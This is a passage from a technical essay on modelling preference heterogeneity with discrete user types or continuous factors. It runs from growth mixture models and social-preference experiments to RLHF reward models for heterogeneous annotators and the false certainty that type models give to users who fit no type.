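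Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) picture this approximation as a few vertical bars under a smooth curve. Each bar's position is a group's mean, and its height is the group's share of the population. They note that researchers often want to interpret the bars as literal subpopulations. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* traces many spurious groups to confusion between finding subgroups and approximating an oddly shaped distribution. Researchers use the same fit statistics for both purposes, but those statistics measure only how well the model describes the distribution.

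In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén responded to Bauer and Curran with further statistical tests and with checks against information from outside the model. His example is a group of pupils whose poor progress in mathematics from grade 7 to grade 10 predicts dropping out of high school.

A check of this kind shows that the groups are related to something important, but groups cut from a continuum can pass it too. The supposed gym enthusiasts would use hotel gyms more often than the indifferent guests, but so would people above any other cut-off compared with those below it. A harder test is whether knowing someone's type improves predictions of gym use once the analyst also knows how much that person would pay. If gym use depends smoothly on that amount, knowing the type wouldn't help in the smooth population.

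### How the number of types depends on the method

In the 240 artificial data sets with choices, one common criterion found the true number of identical types 82% of the time. For mixtures of Gaussians, it was right only 2% of the time, because the fit kept improving as the researchers added types. Another procedure, which starts with six types and empties unnecessary ones during fitting, was right 15% of the time for identical types and 38% for mixtures of Gaussians. Predictive accuracy hardly changed with the criterion, so it alone was little help in determining the number of types.

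In a Dirichlet process mixture, the analyst still influences the number of types by choosing α. With α = 2, the expected number before anyone has answered a question is about eight types among 98 people and about 13 among 1,000. The answers can change this, but α still matters when they are few or ambiguous. Before testing how well different numbers of types predict held-out answers, Chen and colleagues merge any very small type with the nearest large one, because they consider very small types hard to interpret. This would remove a real type that had only two members in the sample.

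Cai and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that more data doesn't settle the number of types if the model assumes the wrong shape for them. An analyst who cares about the types themselves should therefore check whether the same ones appear in a new sample, or when the same people answer again later, because types that change between samples are a poor basis for describing people. Finding the same types again doesn't prove they are real, since a skewed population with no distinct types would also split in roughly the same way each time.

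### When nearly everyone answers differently

People's answers can look far too varied to fit a few types. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked 193 online workers how hospitals should allocate critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 possible policies differed in their effects on life-years saved, survival and access to beds by age group. In one part of the survey, each person compared ten pairs of policies and could prefer either one or be indifferent. The program chose each pair based on the person's previous answers.

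Of the 193 people, 128 gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. Johnston and colleagues describe them as having unique preferences and conclude that people's preferences are diverse enough to make individual interviews worthwhile.

But ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 sequences, so noise alone can make most people look unique. Suppose all 193 people had the same preferences, but said they were indifferent 9% of the time (the rate across the whole survey) and gave the opposite of their real preference 20% of the time. About 150 of them would be expected to give a unique sequence, which is more than the study found. The actual error rate is unknown, but the comparisons were complicated, and participants answered all 21 in the survey in only six and a half minutes on average.

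The figure of 128 is therefore compatible with one type, several types or a continuum. Repeated questions like those Saravanan and colleagues propose would show how much of the variety is noise.

The survey's last question provides more direct evidence about what people wanted. It offered each person two policies, one recommended based on the ten chosen questions and the other based on ten random ones. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 preferred the first and 61 the second. A few policies were popular, but the choices still varied a good deal.

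This result shows that well-chosen questions lead to better recommendations than random ones. It doesn't show how much people gain from individual recommendations, because both policies were based on the person's own answers. To measure that, the researchers could have offered people a choice between the policy recommended for them and the most popular policy overall.

### A strong case for types: social preferences

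Some of the best evidence for a few types comes from experiments on how much people care about other people's money. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss university students make a series of choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. They fitted a model in which everyone of a type has the same four preference parameters, and found three types:

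| Type | Share of students | Would pay to change the other person's payoff by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents for an increase when ahead, 19 cents when behind |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents for an increase when ahead, 7 cents when behind |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | 78 cents for a reduction when behind |

No purely selfish type appeared, although simulations showed that the method would have found one if it existed. A model with one set of preferences for everyone would have missed the third type. In that model, the average student pays 33 cents to increase someone else's payoff when ahead, and reducing someone else's payoff can only be a mistake.

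Bruhin and colleagues report that the three-type model gave nearly everyone a probability close to 0 or 1 of belonging to each type. These assignments and the types' preferences were also stable over time. Models with two or four types gave more ambiguous assignments, and their types changed considerably from one session to the next.

Clean assignments are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that treats everyone within a type as identical produces them whenever people answer enough questions. In the hotel example, a user whose true figure is 4.5 lies almost midway between the types at 2 and 6 and resembles neither. If her answers average 4.5, the model still gives her an 82% probability of belonging to the higher type after three answers, 99% after ten and more than 99.99% after 20. Bruhin and colleagues also chose three types partly because that number gave the cleanest assignments,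 so the clean assignments aren't an independent test.

The stability over time and the predictions for new situations are more convincing. The same students played ten trust games, in which they decided whether to repay another player's trust, and two games in which they could reward or punish another player. The three-type model, with 12 parameters, predicted individual behaviour in these games almost as well as separate estimates for 160 people, with 640 parameters. Its one clear mistake was to predict that people who are averse to being behind would never repay trust, when in fact they did so if the cost was moderate.

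Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, repeated the exercise with 1,731 people from the Swiss population, in four data sets collected in 2017 and 2020. They grouped people by their choices, without first assuming a utility function. Their method is related to the Dirichlet process, but the researcher sets how far a person may be from the centre of their group. This limit determines the number of groups. For example, four people with values of 1, 2, 5 and 6 form one group if the limit is 3, two groups if it is 1, and four if it is 0.4.

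The researchers tried different limits and again settled on three types, which appeared in all four data sets:

- People averse to inequality made up 45–53%. They would pay to help those who had less and to reduce the payoff of those who had more.
- Altruists made up 30–42%. They would pay to help those who had less, but not to reduce anybody's payoff.
- Mostly selfish people made up 10–24%.

With only two groups, the method merged the selfish people with the inequality-averse in one data set and with the altruists in another. Fourth and fifth groups contained less than 2% of people in three of the four data sets and were hard to interpret. Using three groups instead of one made the description much more precise, but further groups added little precision.

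Fehr and colleagues then estimated a two-parameter utility function for each type and used it to predict held-out choices. Across the four data sets, the three types predicted 66.5–72.5% of the choices correctly, compared with 67.9–70.4% for separate estimates for each person. The types did better in two of the four.

This is good evidence that three types are a practical summary, but it doesn't rule out continuous variation. Estimating each person's preferences separately is a weak baseline because it ignores other people's answers. In the hotel example, even a single bell curve does better than separate estimates, although it has the wrong shape for that population. Comparing the types with a hierarchical Bayes model of the same choices would be a harder test.

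The two studies also found different sets of types. Fehr and colleagues found a selfish type and a large inequality-averse type, while Bruhin and colleagues found neither. Differences between the samples may explain part of this. Bruhin and colleagues cite research in which young and highly educated people were less averse to inequality than others, and a German survey of 3,500 people in which about two-thirds disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind. If so, the types may be stable within a population but differ between populations. An interviewer who used the students' three types as a prior for the general public would then have no type for the largest group, people who dislike inequality in both directions.

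## User types in reward learning for AI systems

Developers usually train a language model to give answers people prefer by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

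A reward model normally follows the logit choice rule, with a neural network in place of a list of utilities. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Because the network computes scores from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

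Developers subtract from the reward a penalty of strength c for departing from the original language model's behaviour. The best policy then gives each answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/c), where π₀ is the original model and r is the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to train the language model directly on annotators' comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both DPO and training with a separate reward model usually treat all annotators as if they had the same reward function.

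### Pooling annotators of different types

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Ali Shirali and colleagues examine the effects of this assumption when annotators belong to different types. In one example, three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths. The last two rows of the table compare the types' average reward with the reward that pooled training would learn from unlimited data.

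| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Pooled reward model | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but the pooled model ranks them first. Types A and C each choose medium over short 73% of the time, and type B does so 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. Medium is also chosen over long 50.3% of the time on average. Type B's preference for short summaries is three times as strong as the others' preference for medium, but each person gets only one vote per comparison.

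The error looks tiny, and with c = 1 the pooled policy would choose among the three lengths almost evenly. With c = 0.01, it would write medium summaries 64% of the time, whereas the policy that maximises average reward would almost never write one.

Shirali and colleagues build on an earlier result to show that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset.

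The medium summary may be the right choice. Two of the three types prefer it to short summaries, and two prefer it to long ones, so it would beat either in a majority vote. The case against it depends on comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and we can't tell from choices alone whether type C's annotators are nearly indifferent or just careless.

A more serious problem is that the Borda count depends on which answers the developers happened to compare. In another example, one type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer is best. Pooled training also picks the second answer if the third makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset. At 4%, it picks the first answer instead, even though preferences haven't changed and neither type likes the third answer best.

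Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this could happen with real opinions. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a scale from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers treated Republicans, Democrats and everyone else as three types, and estimated each type's rewards from its answers. The Borda count ranked C first, although it was every group's second or third choice. The average reward was highest for D. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner.

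Across 1,519 survey questions, changing the mix could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases and the top option in 136, so the problem can arise without carefully chosen numbers. These figures are a rough guide to reward learning because the respondents described their own plans instead of choosing something for everybody, and the calculation assumes that everyone with the same political leaning has the same rewards.

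### Why anonymous judgements can't reveal the average

A better algorithm wouldn't fix the problem, because a population with a single type could produce exactly the same percentages as the three types together, which are in the pooled row of the table. If every member's rewards for short, medium and long were 0, 0.013 and 0, they would choose medium over either short or long 50.3% of the time, and short over long 50% of the time.

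Medium has the highest average reward in one population and the lowest in the other. If each person makes only one anonymous comparison, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. Shirali and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can arise with any continuous choice rule, even with only two answers and two types. Extra assumptions or linked answers from the same person can help, as with the identifiability results discussed earlier.

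If developers want one policy for everyone, they need a rule for combining the types, but they don't need to know each user's type. To fit the policy to each user instead, they have to find out that user's type.

### One policy for everyone

A single policy for all users makes sense when a system can't observe their types, or when its developers care more about truth or safety than about individual taste. Shirali and colleagues argue that this policy should maximise a weighted sum of the types' rewards, and that weighting each person equally is the natural choice.

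Their reason is that choices reveal only differences in reward. If the developers instead maximised the reward of the worst-off type, they would select medium in the summary example, where its lowest reward is 1. Adding 10 to every reward of types A and C would not change those types' choices, but type B would then be the worst off under every option, so the rule would select short. A weighted sum avoids this because adding 10 to one type's rewards raises every option's total by the same amount.

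This argument rules out the worst-off rule only when the data consist entirely of choices. If all the types rated the same two reference outcomes at 0 and 1, as in the prenatal interviews, nobody could add 10 to one type's scale, though this again assumes that each outcome is equally good or bad for everyone. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

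Even limited information about annotators helps to estimate the average. If the dataset links pairs of judgements by the same person, a program can estimate how much the reward difference between two answers varies across people. Call the average difference m and its variance V. The share of people who choose one answer over the other is then approximately

σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. For medium against short, m is −0.33 and V is 3.56. The average alone predicts that 42% choose medium, and the correction raises this to 49%, close to the true 50.3%. A program that knows V can therefore recognise that a nearly even split is compatible with a clear difference in average reward.

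If every type judges every pair, one exact method is to keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. In the summary example, all three types prefer short to medium in 6.9% of cases and medium to short in 2.5%. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous cases, which correctly reflects its higher average, but the method discards 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-style loss guaranteed to find the best policy has to discard disagreements in the same way.

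The exact method was tested on a language model with eight billion parameters and three simulated user types, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Pooled reward learning matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the unanimous method on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7% respectively. The comparison favours the unanimous method because the three types were asked about each pair repeatedly until they agreed, which would be expensive with paid annotators.

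Their more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the data for ordinary training. This uses all the judgements, but the developers first have to learn the types. They could also use these models to serve each user separately.

### A reward model for each type

Robotics researchers were learning rewards by type before RLHF became standard for language models. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), Nikolaidis and colleagues learned the types from people's behaviour instead of their answers to questions. They grouped the sequences of actions people took in a shared task, then learned a reward function for each group using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards under which the observed actions would make sense.

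The robot treats a new partner's type as a hidden variable. As the partner works, the robot updates the probability of each type and uses these probabilities to choose its own actions. The planning problem resembles Boutilier's model of an interview, except that the evidence comes from actions the partner would have taken anyway, so collecting it takes no extra time. However, the robot can only distinguish types that act differently in this task.

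With language models, the simplest version of this approach trains a separate reward model on each type's comparisons. This requires enough data for every type, and Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) object in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that developers have to fix the set of models in advance. Most of the recent methods instead use one network for all users and describe each user by a short list of numbers.

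### Prototypes, latent vectors and shared factors

A prototype model represents each user as a blend of a few typical users. One such method, PAL, gives each user an ideal point in a space of possible answers and scores an answer higher the closer it lies to that point.

A blend of types is different from a probability over types. If an adviser gives a user a 70% probability of being type A and a 30% probability of being type B, further answers should move those probabilities towards 0 or 1. If the user is instead a blend of 70% prototype A and 30% prototype B, further answers should confirm those proportions.

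Variational Preference Learning (VPL), introduced in 2024, describes each user with a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the developers don't choose. An encoder network takes the user's comparisons of answers and produces a bell curve over possible vectors. The program draws a vector from this curve, and a second network scores answers using the text and the vector. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalises bell curves that differ from a standard one centred on zero.

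The penalty can make the method fail. If the encoder produces the standard curve for every user, the penalty is zero, but the vector carries no information about the user. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often collapses in this way and becomes an ordinary pooled reward model.

For each user, the method creates an imaginary second user who made the opposite choice in every comparison. It then trains the encoder to give the two users vectors centred on opposite points, with equal uncertainty. An encoder that ignored the choices would give both users the same vector, so this requirement discourages collapse. The method also changes how the networks transform and use the vector.

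Kim and Kim tested it on simulated users. In one dataset, two types of user ranked descriptions of pets and disagreed only about dogs and cats. In the others, each user always preferred the answer that scored higher on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. GPT-4 provided the scores. The table shows how often each method, using a language model with eight billion parameters, correctly predicted a user's choice.

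| Simulated users | Pooled | VPL | With imaginary opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, varied prompts | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, varied prompts | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types, no component of VPL's vector varied noticeably between users. In the two-type test with varied prompts, 91% of the components did vary, but VPL still predicted no better than the pooled model. One possible reason is that helpful answers are often also honest, so the two types rarely disagree.

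Low-rank reward models make the users' numbers easier to estimate. They assume that the reward function of user i is

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 × φ₁(x, y) + λ_i2 × φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_iJ × φ_J(x, y).

All users share the same J factors φ, but each user has their own weights λ. If the factors measured detail and warmth, one answer might score 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and its alternative 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A user with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth would value the answers at 2 and 0.5, and would pick the first 82% of the time. Once a program has learned the factors from earlier users, it only has to estimate J weights for a new user.

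*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that its low-rank method, PReF, can estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 questions and outperform a standard reward model after five answers. *LoRe* (2025) reports better predictions for new users than earlier methods.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, also infer a user's weights from pairwise choices. They calculate a posterior distribution for the weights and use its mean to merge several language models that each specialise in one reward. In simulations, their 90% intervals were well calibrated, containing the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. However, the simulated users followed the method's own model and prior. In six pairs of simulated personas, each persona preferred the model fitted to its own feedback, and a small trial with people showed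 a similar pattern.

### How well the methods predict new users

The broadest comparison comes from Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They tested the methods on three groups of new users:

- 1,000 simulated users, with 9 comparisons each;
- 20 real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons each;
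- 623 real people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, with about 10 comparisons each.

Their own method, VRF, combines several of the ideas above. It represents each user and each of 8 or 12 shared factors as a bell curve, and gives a factor more weight the closer its curve is to the user's. Like Chajewska and Koller's estimates, the user's curve depends most on the most informative observations and narrows as she makes more comparisons.

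The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Simulated users | Summary annotators | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Latent vector (VPL) | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Prototypes (PAL) | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Low-rank factors (LoRe) | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Uncertain blend of factors (VRF) | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

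The pooled model did better than all three older methods on the simulated users and came within a percentage point of the best of them on the real users. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for simulated users it had trained on, but only 81.1% for new ones, well below the pooled model. These results contradict the claims made for PReF and LoRe, although Lee and colleagues ran the tests themselves and were proposing a rival method.

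VRF did best throughout, but its lead over the pooled model was only 1.4 percentage points on PRISM, or about one more correct prediction in 70 for a typical user. VRF looks much better in the simulated test because each comparison there was between the best and worst of eight answers, which are easy to tell apart.

We don't know how much accuracy can improve with real users. If they would often contradict themselves when asked the same question twice, 62% accuracy might be close to the best possible. Using a much larger language model raised VRF's accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points, so model size doesn't seem to be the main limit.

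Better predictions should also lead to better answers. Lee and colleagues had each reward model choose among eight candidate answers for PRISM users, and VRF's choices won most often. But the judge was another language model that had read a profile of the user, rather than the user.

Sun and colleagues found larger gains with real people by using response times as well as choices. They took data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, treated a few of them as a new type, and trained a small language model on the rest. The model then predicted the new people's choices from a few examples.

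| Examples from the new type | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

A single choice shows which option a person prefers, and the response time adds some information about how strongly, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the model that Sun and colleagues use, the average response time is 0.19 units when the reward difference is 2, and 0.24 units when it is 0.5.

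The claim that choices alone can't reveal a new user's rewards is too strong. The proof covers a simplified network that can only apply a fixed linear formula to the average of the examples. As explained earlier, enough varied comparisons do determine a person's weights under the logit rule. The participants in the experiment had also already rated every food, and the program used these ratings as features, which a chatbot wouldn't have.

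### What varied users reveal about shared factors

A low-rank model can serve a new user well only if earlier users' choices have revealed the factors she cares about. Suppose every earlier user gives detail and warmth equal weight. Their choices reveal only the sum of the two for each answer, so an answer with a total of 4 could be detailed and cold or brief and warm. If a new user cares only about warmth, the model can't identify the warm answers, and a handful of her own comparisons can't supply that information for every possible answer. Choices from a few earlier users who cared only about warmth would have supplied it.

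*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) states this idea as a theorem about how quickly a system can learn. Its condition is that the users' weights cover every direction in which a mistake about the factors could change some user's best answer. This condition holds if the weights vary in all J directions, which requires at least J users.

When the condition holds, a simple method that repeatedly refits the model and favours the answers that currently look best has bounded regret, meaning that the total loss from worse answers stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. According to the theorem, when the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for an average loss of ε grows only with log(1/ε).

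The theorem depends on several other conditions:

- Every user's rewards are a weighted sum of the same factors.
- Choices follow the logit rule.
- The data show which user made each choice.
- Each user's best answer beats all others by at least some fixed margin.
- The possible models form a compact set, which roughly means that they are bounded and vary continuously.

The last two conditions seem to make the diversity condition redundant. If two models in such a set give every current user almost the same rewards, they can't differ on anyone's best answer, because the margin is too large. The diversity condition could then never fail, so the proof that it is necessary would apply to no actual case. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets supports this reading, since it assumes the margin and the compact set but not diversity.

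The theorems also cover only a fixed group of users, but variety among earlier users probably matters most for predicting the preferences of new ones. In Kang's main simulation, 10 users with 10 factors made 400,000 comparisons, about 40,000 each. The loss leveled off as predicted, but these results provide little evidence about learning from ten comparisons. A more relevant test would be to learn the factors from similar users in one run and varied users in another, then compare the predictions for new users.

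### Types or continuous factors

Discrete types are a special case of low-rank factors. If each of eight factors is the reward function of one type, a user of type 3 has a weight of 1 on the third factor and 0 on the rest. With unlimited data, the low-rank model can therefore match a model with discrete types and also describe people whose preferences fall between types.

With little data, modelling users as types has an advantage if the types fit the users. In the ideal case, three yes/no answers can identify a user's type out of eight, whereas a program that describes the user by continuous weights has to estimate eight separate weights. A good prior over the weights reduces this difference, as hierarchical Bayes does in market research.

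The current experiments hardly test whether types or continuous variation describe users better. Kim and Kim's users belonged to types by construction. The simulated users in Lee and colleagues' table in effect did too, because each put on average about 99% of their weight on one of ten scoring models. VRF's success with these users doesn't favour continuous variation, since VRF can also put nearly all of a user's weight on one factor.

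Real users provide weak evidence for blends. VRF was slightly more accurate than the pooled model on PRISM, where it worked best with 12 factors. But that doesn't mean there are 12 types of user, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare VRF with a model that assigns each person to one type. For now, a blend with a prior learned from earlier users seems safer, because it can represent both clear types and people in between. Researchers could test whether types do better by keeping the same factors and PRISM users, restricting each user to one of a few fixed sets of weights, and checking which model predicts better after one, five and ten comparisons.

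## Users whom no type fits

A type model can assign nearly all its probability to one type even when the user fits none of them. Asking more questions may not help, and can make the mistake worse.

### How answers build up false certainty

Suppose there are two equally common types and a series of similar yes/no questions. Members of type 1 say yes with probability 0.8, and members of type 2 with probability 0.3. The actual user says yes with probability 0.6.

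Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of type 1 by 0.8/0.3, which adds 0.981 to the log odds. Each no multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, which subtracts 1.253. The average change per answer is 0.6 × 0.981 − 0.4 × 1.253 = 0.087. After 50 questions with 30 yes answers, the log odds are 4.37 and type 1 has a probability of 99%. The model then predicts a yes 79% of the time, although a simple count of the answers gives 60%.

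Chance variation in the answers can also lead the model to favour the other type. Out of 100 users exactly like this one, the model would assign about 56 a probability above 98% of being type 1, and about 16 a probability above 98% of being type 2.

Now suppose the model lets people of the same type differ. Each person has their own probability of saying yes, and these probabilities vary around the type's mean with a standard deviation of 0.12 for type 1 and 0.14 for type 2. The table compares the two models for a user who says yes 60% of the time.

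| Questions | Identical members: probability of type 1 | Identical members: predicted yes | With variation: probability of type 1 | With variation: predicted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 65% | 59% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 79% | 65% | 60% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 80% | 68% | 60% |

The model with variation predicts correctly without ever identifying the user's type. The prediction of the model without variation gets worse as the user answers more questions.

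Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, observed something similar with real people. Their types are 2,058 profiles, each built from one US participant's answers to over 500 questions. A language model predicted how someone with each profile would answer 91 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The researchers estimated how common each profile is from about 70,000 respondents. They then used the answers of 17,692 other respondents to predict how those people had answered five further questions. The table shows the log-loss, which is lower for better predictions.

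| Questions asked | Each question depends on earlier answers | Same list for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| 86 (all) | 0.998 | 0.998 |

For simulated users drawn from the profiles, predictions improved with more questions. For real users, predictions from the fixed list were best after 20 questions and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that adaptive questioning can settle on the wrong profiles too early and then choose questions that only refine the mistake.

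The damage was small here. Between 20 and 86 questions, the typical probability that the fixed-list method gave to a person's actual answer fell from 37.6% to 36.9%. The damage was much larger when the researchers made the profiles more rigid by giving each profile's most likely answer a probability of 90%. The fixed list's log-loss then rose from 1.03 after five questions to 1.47 after all 86, which is worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of the four possible answers a probability of 25%.

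Variation within types also mattered in a tutoring experiment in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026). The program can answer in six teaching styles. For each of 24 questions, it shows a student, played by a language model, two answers, and the student picks one. Students lose utility when they aren't shown the two best answers. This loss rose by 9–30%, depending on the group of students, when a single type with almost no variation replaced the prior learned from earlier students. In the development tests, a single bell curve with a learned spread did as well as several types.

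### Where the misfit comes from

A small group may be missing from the database. If 2% of women have a distinctive kind of utility function, a sample of 51 women has a 36% chance of including none of them. An analyst would need about 150 women for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one woman isn't enough to learn a type from. People can also be missing for reasons connected with their preferences. The 19 women who didn't complete the prenatal interview may have found its gambles with death more upsetting than the others did.

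The database may also come from a different population than the new users. If only the proportions of the types differ, extra questions can make up for it. Suppose 90% of the database belongs to type 1 of the example, but 90% of the new users belong to type 2. A new type 2 user starts with log odds of 2.2 in favour of type 1 instead of 2.2 against it. Each answer moves the log odds towards type 2 by 0.58 on average, so she needs about eight extra questions. If the new population contains a type that the old one lacked, no number of questions will add it to the list of types.

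Health economists, who ask the public to value states of health, have tested priors from other populations on real data. Kharroubi (2018), in *Valuation of preference-based measures*, expects these values to differ systematically between countries for social and cultural reasons. British answers can still help to estimate the values of other populations. Kharroubi (2017), in *Bayesian nonparametric estimation of EQ-5D utilities for United States*, used them as a prior for American valuations of 42 health states, and the estimates were much more precise than those from the American data alone.

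Similarity between the two cultures may explain part of this success. *Modeling SF-6D Health Utilities* points out that earlier studies of this kind assumed cultural similarity and plenty of data from each country. It applied the method to Lebanon, again with British data as the prior, and the predictions again improved. However, both studies used a whole survey from the new country to correct the prior, and a single user's answers to five questions can correct it much less. The studies also estimated values for a population, so they don't show how well a foreign prior would serve an unusual individual.

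Within one population, people who have lived through an outcome tend to value it more highly than people who imagine it. Chajewska and Koller propose adding such facts to the model, so that the distribution of a person's utility depends on whether she has experienced the outcome. This requires asking each user only one factual question. But the database must then contain enough people with the experience and enough without it, which is difficult when it covers 51 women.

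A person's utilities may also change. Chajewska, Koller and Parr suggest modelling the probability of such a change, and call this application "more philosophically controversial". The two plans from the clustering example show why. With a utility of 0.4 for o2, plan 2 is better only if the utility of o3 is above 0.6. Suppose a woman values o3 at 0.55 today, but women like her usually value it at 0.65 after living through it. Plan 1 is better by her present utilities, but plan 2 is better by her probable later ones. Even with a better forecast of the change, the adviser would still have to decide which utilities to follow.

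Systems that keep old answers can be slow to adjust when a user's preferences change. In the yes/no example, suppose a user answers 50 questions as a typical member of type 1 and then starts answering like type 2. On average, the model needs another 46 answers to give the two types equal probability. If the program instead shrinks the old log odds by 10% before adding each new answer, about six answers are enough. The drawback is that, for a user who stays type 1, the probability of type 1 then levels off at around 99.5%, however many questions she answers.

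### What the remedies cost in questions

The easiest remedy is to check whether a user's answers would be unusual for every type. This needs a separate calculation, because the type probabilities only compare the types with one another. Only about 1 in 1,000 people of type 1 would say yes to 30 or fewer of 50 questions, so the answers that made the model 99% certain were also a clear sign that the user might not fit any type.

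Chajewska and Koller suggest asking such people extra questions, which can show whether the odd answers were just due to fatigue. For everyone else, the check requires no extra questions. However, it works poorly in short interviews. For example, saying yes to six of the first ten questions isn't suspicious, because 12% of type 1 members would say yes six times or fewer.

Many of the users flagged as fitting no type will actually fit one. Suppose 2% of users fit no type, and the check catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among 1,000 users, it then flags ten who fit no type and about ten who do.

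Chajewska and Koller also recommend asking a few redundant questions, whose answers the model can already predict. In the example of health and wealth, three answers would determine the fourth if utilities were additive. The person values "healthy and wealthy" at 5, "healthy and poor" at 2 and "sick and poor" at 0, so an additive model predicts 3 for "sick and wealthy". She answers 1, so this one extra question reveals that the additive model doesn't fit her.

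Noise makes this harder, because the errors in all four answers affect the comparison. If each answer's error has a standard deviation of σ, the gap between the prediction and the answer has a standard deviation of 2σ, so a gap smaller than about 4σ isn't convincing. Yes/no questions give even less information. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of type 1 members would need roughly 40 redundant questions to catch 90% of users who say yes with probability 0.6, far more than interviews in this literature usually contain.

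Another remedy is to add a broad type that could produce almost any pattern of answers. In the yes/no example, we can give a 5% prior probability to a third type whose members' chances of saying yes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After six yeses in ten questions, this type has a probability of only 7%. After 30 yeses in 50 questions, its probability is 77%, and the predicted chance of a yes is 64%, instead of 79% without the broad type. Predictions for users who fit one of the original types barely change. For a type 1 member who says yes to eight of ten questions, the difference is about 0.1 percentage points.

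Puech and colleagues include a broad type of this kind. After n students, its prior probability is at least 20/(20 + n), which is 71% after eight students and 5% after 350. An unusual early student therefore gets more protection than an unusual late one, which makes sense if later students are less likely to differ from everyone before them.

The program can also ignore the learned prior and learn about each user separately. It does this until the prior has predicted earlier students' choices better than separate learning would have. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, using the prior without this test led to a loss 13% higher than separate learning did. With the test, the loss was within 1% of the loss from separate learning.

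But the program makes this decision for the whole population, based on its average success with earlier users. If types work well for most people, it will keep using them for the few they don't fit. On three groups of new students, the complete method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss from choosing styles at random, compared with 27–30% for separate learning. Puech and colleagues warn that these averages don't imply a gain for every kind of student. Two rival methods that assumed everyone varies around one average did worse than separate learning on one of the groups, removing 23% of the loss compared with 30%.

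For a medical decision, returning to individual elicitation means conducting the full interview. If 5% of the 9,800 people with short interviews in the earlier accounting example also had the full one, the total would rise from 63,200 assessments to 71,040, and the share of assessments saved would fall only from 71% to 68%. Full interviews for a few unusual people are therefore practical if the analyst can identify them after six answers.

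### Choosing for the worst case

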